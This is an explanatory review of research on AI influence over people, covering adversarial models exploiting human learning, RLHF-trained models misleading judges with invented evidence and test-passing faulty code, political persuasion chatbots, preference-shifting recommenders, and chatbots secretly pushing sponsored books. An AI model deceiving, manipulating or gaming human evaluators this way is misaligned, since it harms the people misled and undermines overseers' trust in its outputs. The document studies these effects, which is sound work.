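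The adversary needed a model of the right kind of player. Another adversary, trained against a standard learning algorithm, got that algorithm to choose the target 73% of the time. Against the network fitted to people, it succeeded only 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the adversary trained on that network.

The adversary also had information about each individual, because the learner model tracked the person's choices during the game and passed its hidden state to the adversary. In effect, the researchers supplied a general model of how people learn, updated with that person's choices. Measuring how much the individual history added would require running the same game with an adversary without access to it.

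In another task, people saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for a common shape and do nothing for a rare one. The adversary controlled only when the rare shapes appeared. It put more of them towards the end, when people were more likely to press the bar by mistake. People made an average of 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the rare shapes came at random. Like bluffing at an equilibrium rate, this worked without any information about the individual.

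The last task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person received 20 units of money and could send some to the adversary. The experimenter tripled that amount, and the adversary decided how much to send back. One version of the adversary earned a reward equal to the money it kept. It learned to repay generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and repay nothing in the last round.

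A second version of the adversary had a sparse, simple reward. At the end of the game, it received minus the difference between the two players' totals, and it received nothing before then. If the person sent 10 units, the adversary could return 10 of the resulting 30, and both players would have 20. But if the person sent only 4, they would have 16 left and the adversary would have 12, so any repayment would widen the gap. The adversary therefore had to win the person's trust before it could equalize the totals. It learned to repay generously in early rounds and finished with a smaller gap than the version trained for profit.

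A sparse reward was therefore enough to train a network to shape people's trust over several rounds. But the network trained against a model of people that the researchers had built. It learned from the reward how to exploit that model, and the experiment doesn't show that it would have developed a model of people from reward alone.

### Wrong answers that look right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people approve of. In one task, a language model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In another, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Then 35 people judged whether the answers about the stories were correct, with three minutes for each answer, and 10 students judged whether the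 programs were correct, with ten minutes for each program.

Training used an automatic score in place of human approval. For the reading task, the researchers tried two scoring models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and one trained on general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programming task, a program earned one point if its output passed the two simplest tests. The researchers chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

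Training made people more likely to approve of the answers but barely made the answers more accurate. The table shows the increase in approval in percentage points, how often people misjudged answers, and how often they approved of wrong ones.

| Task and score used in training | Increase in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
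| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model produced some faulty programs that passed every test people wrote for them. Its programs were also harder to read, so people relied more on those tests.

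This is deception judged by its effect, but unlike the chatbots that learned to pick out manipulable simulated users, these models had no information about the individual. The programming model may not have needed any knowledge of people. The researchers had studied how people check programs and based a reward rule on one weakness in that checking, so the model could have learned to exploit the weakness through trial and error alone.

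A later re-examination weakens the evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reading model was given only the beginning of each story, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The scoring models were never given the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it.

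Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used general preferences, but gave both models the full story. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again and kept the newer model, it learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose.

The tests covered only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the experiment with human judges. The original judges did approve more wrong answers, so the finding about people still holds. But it came from training in which the model usually couldn't find the right answer and its scorer couldn't recognise one, so it is weak evidence of how often models learn to mislead people when honest answers can earn more reward.

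### What makes a chatbot persuasive about politics

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared several possible sources of persuasiveness in one set of experiments. They had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Each model was instructed to argue for a particular position, and people rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, a conversation moved people about 9 points towards the model's position, compared with a control group.

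The table shows how many points different changes added.

| Change | Added persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size as the older one | 3.50 |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness, open models | 2.32 |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Training open models to imitate persuasive conversations | 0.26 (could be chance) |
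| Telling the model to use facts and evidence instead of just "be persuasive" | 2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |

The researchers trained a scoring model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the scoring model picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This raised a small Llama model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Trial and error on thousands of people produced general knowledge that the chatbot could use on someone new.

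The advantage of facts and evidence is more surprising. The researchers also tried moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's own experiences. Both depend heavily on understanding the listener, and both did worse than simply instructing the AI to be persuasive. The most successful approaches put more checkable claims into the conversation.

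Automated checks rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but the more persuasive models and methods tended to be less accurate. Only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make facts up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so falsehood itself doesn't seem to have helped.

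A later series of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters were paid to prepare and to win people over, but the AI models still moved opinions 4.6 points further. After coaching from a tool built around the AI that had beaten them, the debaters who returned still trailed by 4.1 points.

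The AI wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims changed more minds.

The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from volume, because if it had won by understanding each person better, it should have kept some of its lead with shorter messages. The experiment can't show whether speed, length or the number of claims mattered, because the limits changed all three together. Even an AI that only ties with elite debaters may understand people quite well.

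General knowledge of what changes minds doesn't necessarily apply to what makes people act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 people, in which chatbots could raise the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the experiments showed no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour.

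### How much does information about the person add?

In the 2025 experiments, personal information added 0.43 points, about a twentieth of the average effect of a conversation. The researchers supplied this information in several ways. In the simplest, the chatbot's instructions included the person's initial rating and their explanation of it. In the most elaborate, a scoring model also used nine facts such as age, gender and party to choose replies. No method added more than one point.

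However, these comparisons measure the value of having a file on the person, not of modeling the person, because a chatbot without the file could still read and respond to everything the person wrote. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by AI. Some of that gain may have come from answering each person's objections, and some from giving them more to read. Researchers could separate the two by showing each person a conversation the chatbot had with someone else and comparing the effects.

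Later work has only partly confirmed the small effect of personalisation. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested appeals for donations. Messages written for the recipient's demographic group raised more money than generic ones in only one of its two studies. Messages written for the wrong group did worse than generic ones, which suggests that, as in Hanabi, acting on a wrong belief about someone can be worse than having no belief.

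*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes the same disagreement in its review of the field. Some experiments found that messages matched to people's personalities or values beat generic ones, while other large studies found that targeting added little to a strong generic prompt. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that researchers may disagree partly because they define and carry out personalisation differently. For example, knowing someone's age and party is much less informative than knowing their fears.

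That gap matters most for manipulation, because a con artist who knows that a target is lonely and in debt can use that in ways that a political chatbot with a list of demographic facts can't. Akbulut and colleagues studied manipulation but left highly personalised techniques aimed at vulnerable people to future work. The small effect of personalisation on political opinions is therefore a poor guide to how much an intimate model of someone would help a manipulator.

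### Recommender systems and changing tastes

Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products that people see, often learn from clicks. A system can get more clicks by predicting people's tastes better or by changing those tastes into ones that are easier to satisfy.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) tested this with simulated users. An ordinary system's recommendations scored 7.49 when judged by the tastes users ended up with, but −0.08 when judged by the tastes they started with. When the researchers penalised the system for shifting tastes, the scores were 5.28 and 6.21 respectively. The penalty reduced engagement somewhat, but the recommendations now suited users' original tastes.

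No one instructed the system to change people's tastes. It learned to do so because that earned more reward. But the simulation relied on assumptions about how tastes respond to recommendations, so it can't show how far real people's tastes would move.

Click records from a real platform can't show on their own whether a recommendation system changes people's tastes. If someone watches more conspiracy videos every month, the system may have changed their tastes or responded to tastes they already had. A good field experiment would randomly assign people to a click-trained system or an alternative, then measure what they choose when neither system is recommending anything. Even if the click-trained system did change people's tastes, it might not have a rich model of its users. It could have learned from millions of clicks that people who watch one kind of video tend to stay longer after seeing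 another.

### When influence counts as manipulation

Accurate, relevant evidence can change someone's opinion without bypassing or exploiting their judgement, so a change of opinion alone doesn't show manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues tried to separate persuasion from manipulation by giving Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In one condition, they also told it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt, and in another they told it not to deceive. A control group read cards that argued for one side.

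In conversations about public policy, the model used at least one of these tactics in 30.3% of replies when told to and in 8.8% when not. On three of the four measures of belief and behaviour, the model influenced people more than the cards did in both conditions, with no significant difference between the two. Ordinary argument could therefore explain its influence on those measures. For health and financial choices, telling the model to manipulate people increased some changes of belief.

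Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief and behaviour. They may have put people off, or the model may have used them more with people who were already resisting. Knowing which tactic works on whom would help a manipulator, but this experiment didn't test whether the model could predict this.

The number of claims in a conversation is harder to classify as persuasive or manipulative. In the experiments with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found that people could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied. A rapid stream of claims that nobody can check might inform people or overwhelm their judgement, and a change on a 100-point scale can't distinguish between the two.

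Shopping offers a clearer test because researchers can randomly choose what the chatbot promotes. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were secretly sponsored. The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book and how well they identified the promoted books. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero on identification.

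| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The sponsored books were chosen at random, so the chatbot promoted them regardless of whether they suited the reader. This makes the result much better evidence of manipulation than a change in political opinion would be. But most of the effect remained despite the warning and labels, so most of it didn't depend on secrecy. The stakes were also low, and about two thirds of people took a dollar instead of the book they had chosen.

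The chatbot could ask people what they liked to read, so it may have tailored its sales pitch to them. It may also have praised sponsored books in ways that appeal to almost anyone. Repeating the experiment with a chatbot that used the same pitch for everyone would show how much tailoring helped.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes experiments by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden aims steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, even when they weren't told which tactics to use. As with Gemini, the researchers supplied the aim, so the result shows that the chatbots can manipulate people but not that they tend to do so unprompted.

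Outside a laboratory, a chatbot also needs an opportunity to persuade. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some of the chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued its case moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations.

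Part of the reason was that the secret persuader rarely had an opening to bring up basic income. Four in ten people never heard it mention the subject, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. But people who did hear its arguments moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations, and those whose habits gave it more openings moved no further than the rest. It usually slipped in only a sentence or two. The study tested one restrained instruction on one issue, and a company that trained its chatbot to persuade might shift people's views more.

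Hiding the persuasion made it weaker in both experiments. When the bookselling chatbot tried to be subtle, its effect relative to the search engine fell by about half. The everyday chatbot had to keep its arguments short, and its users still rated it as more biased than the control group rated theirs and were less willing to keep using it.
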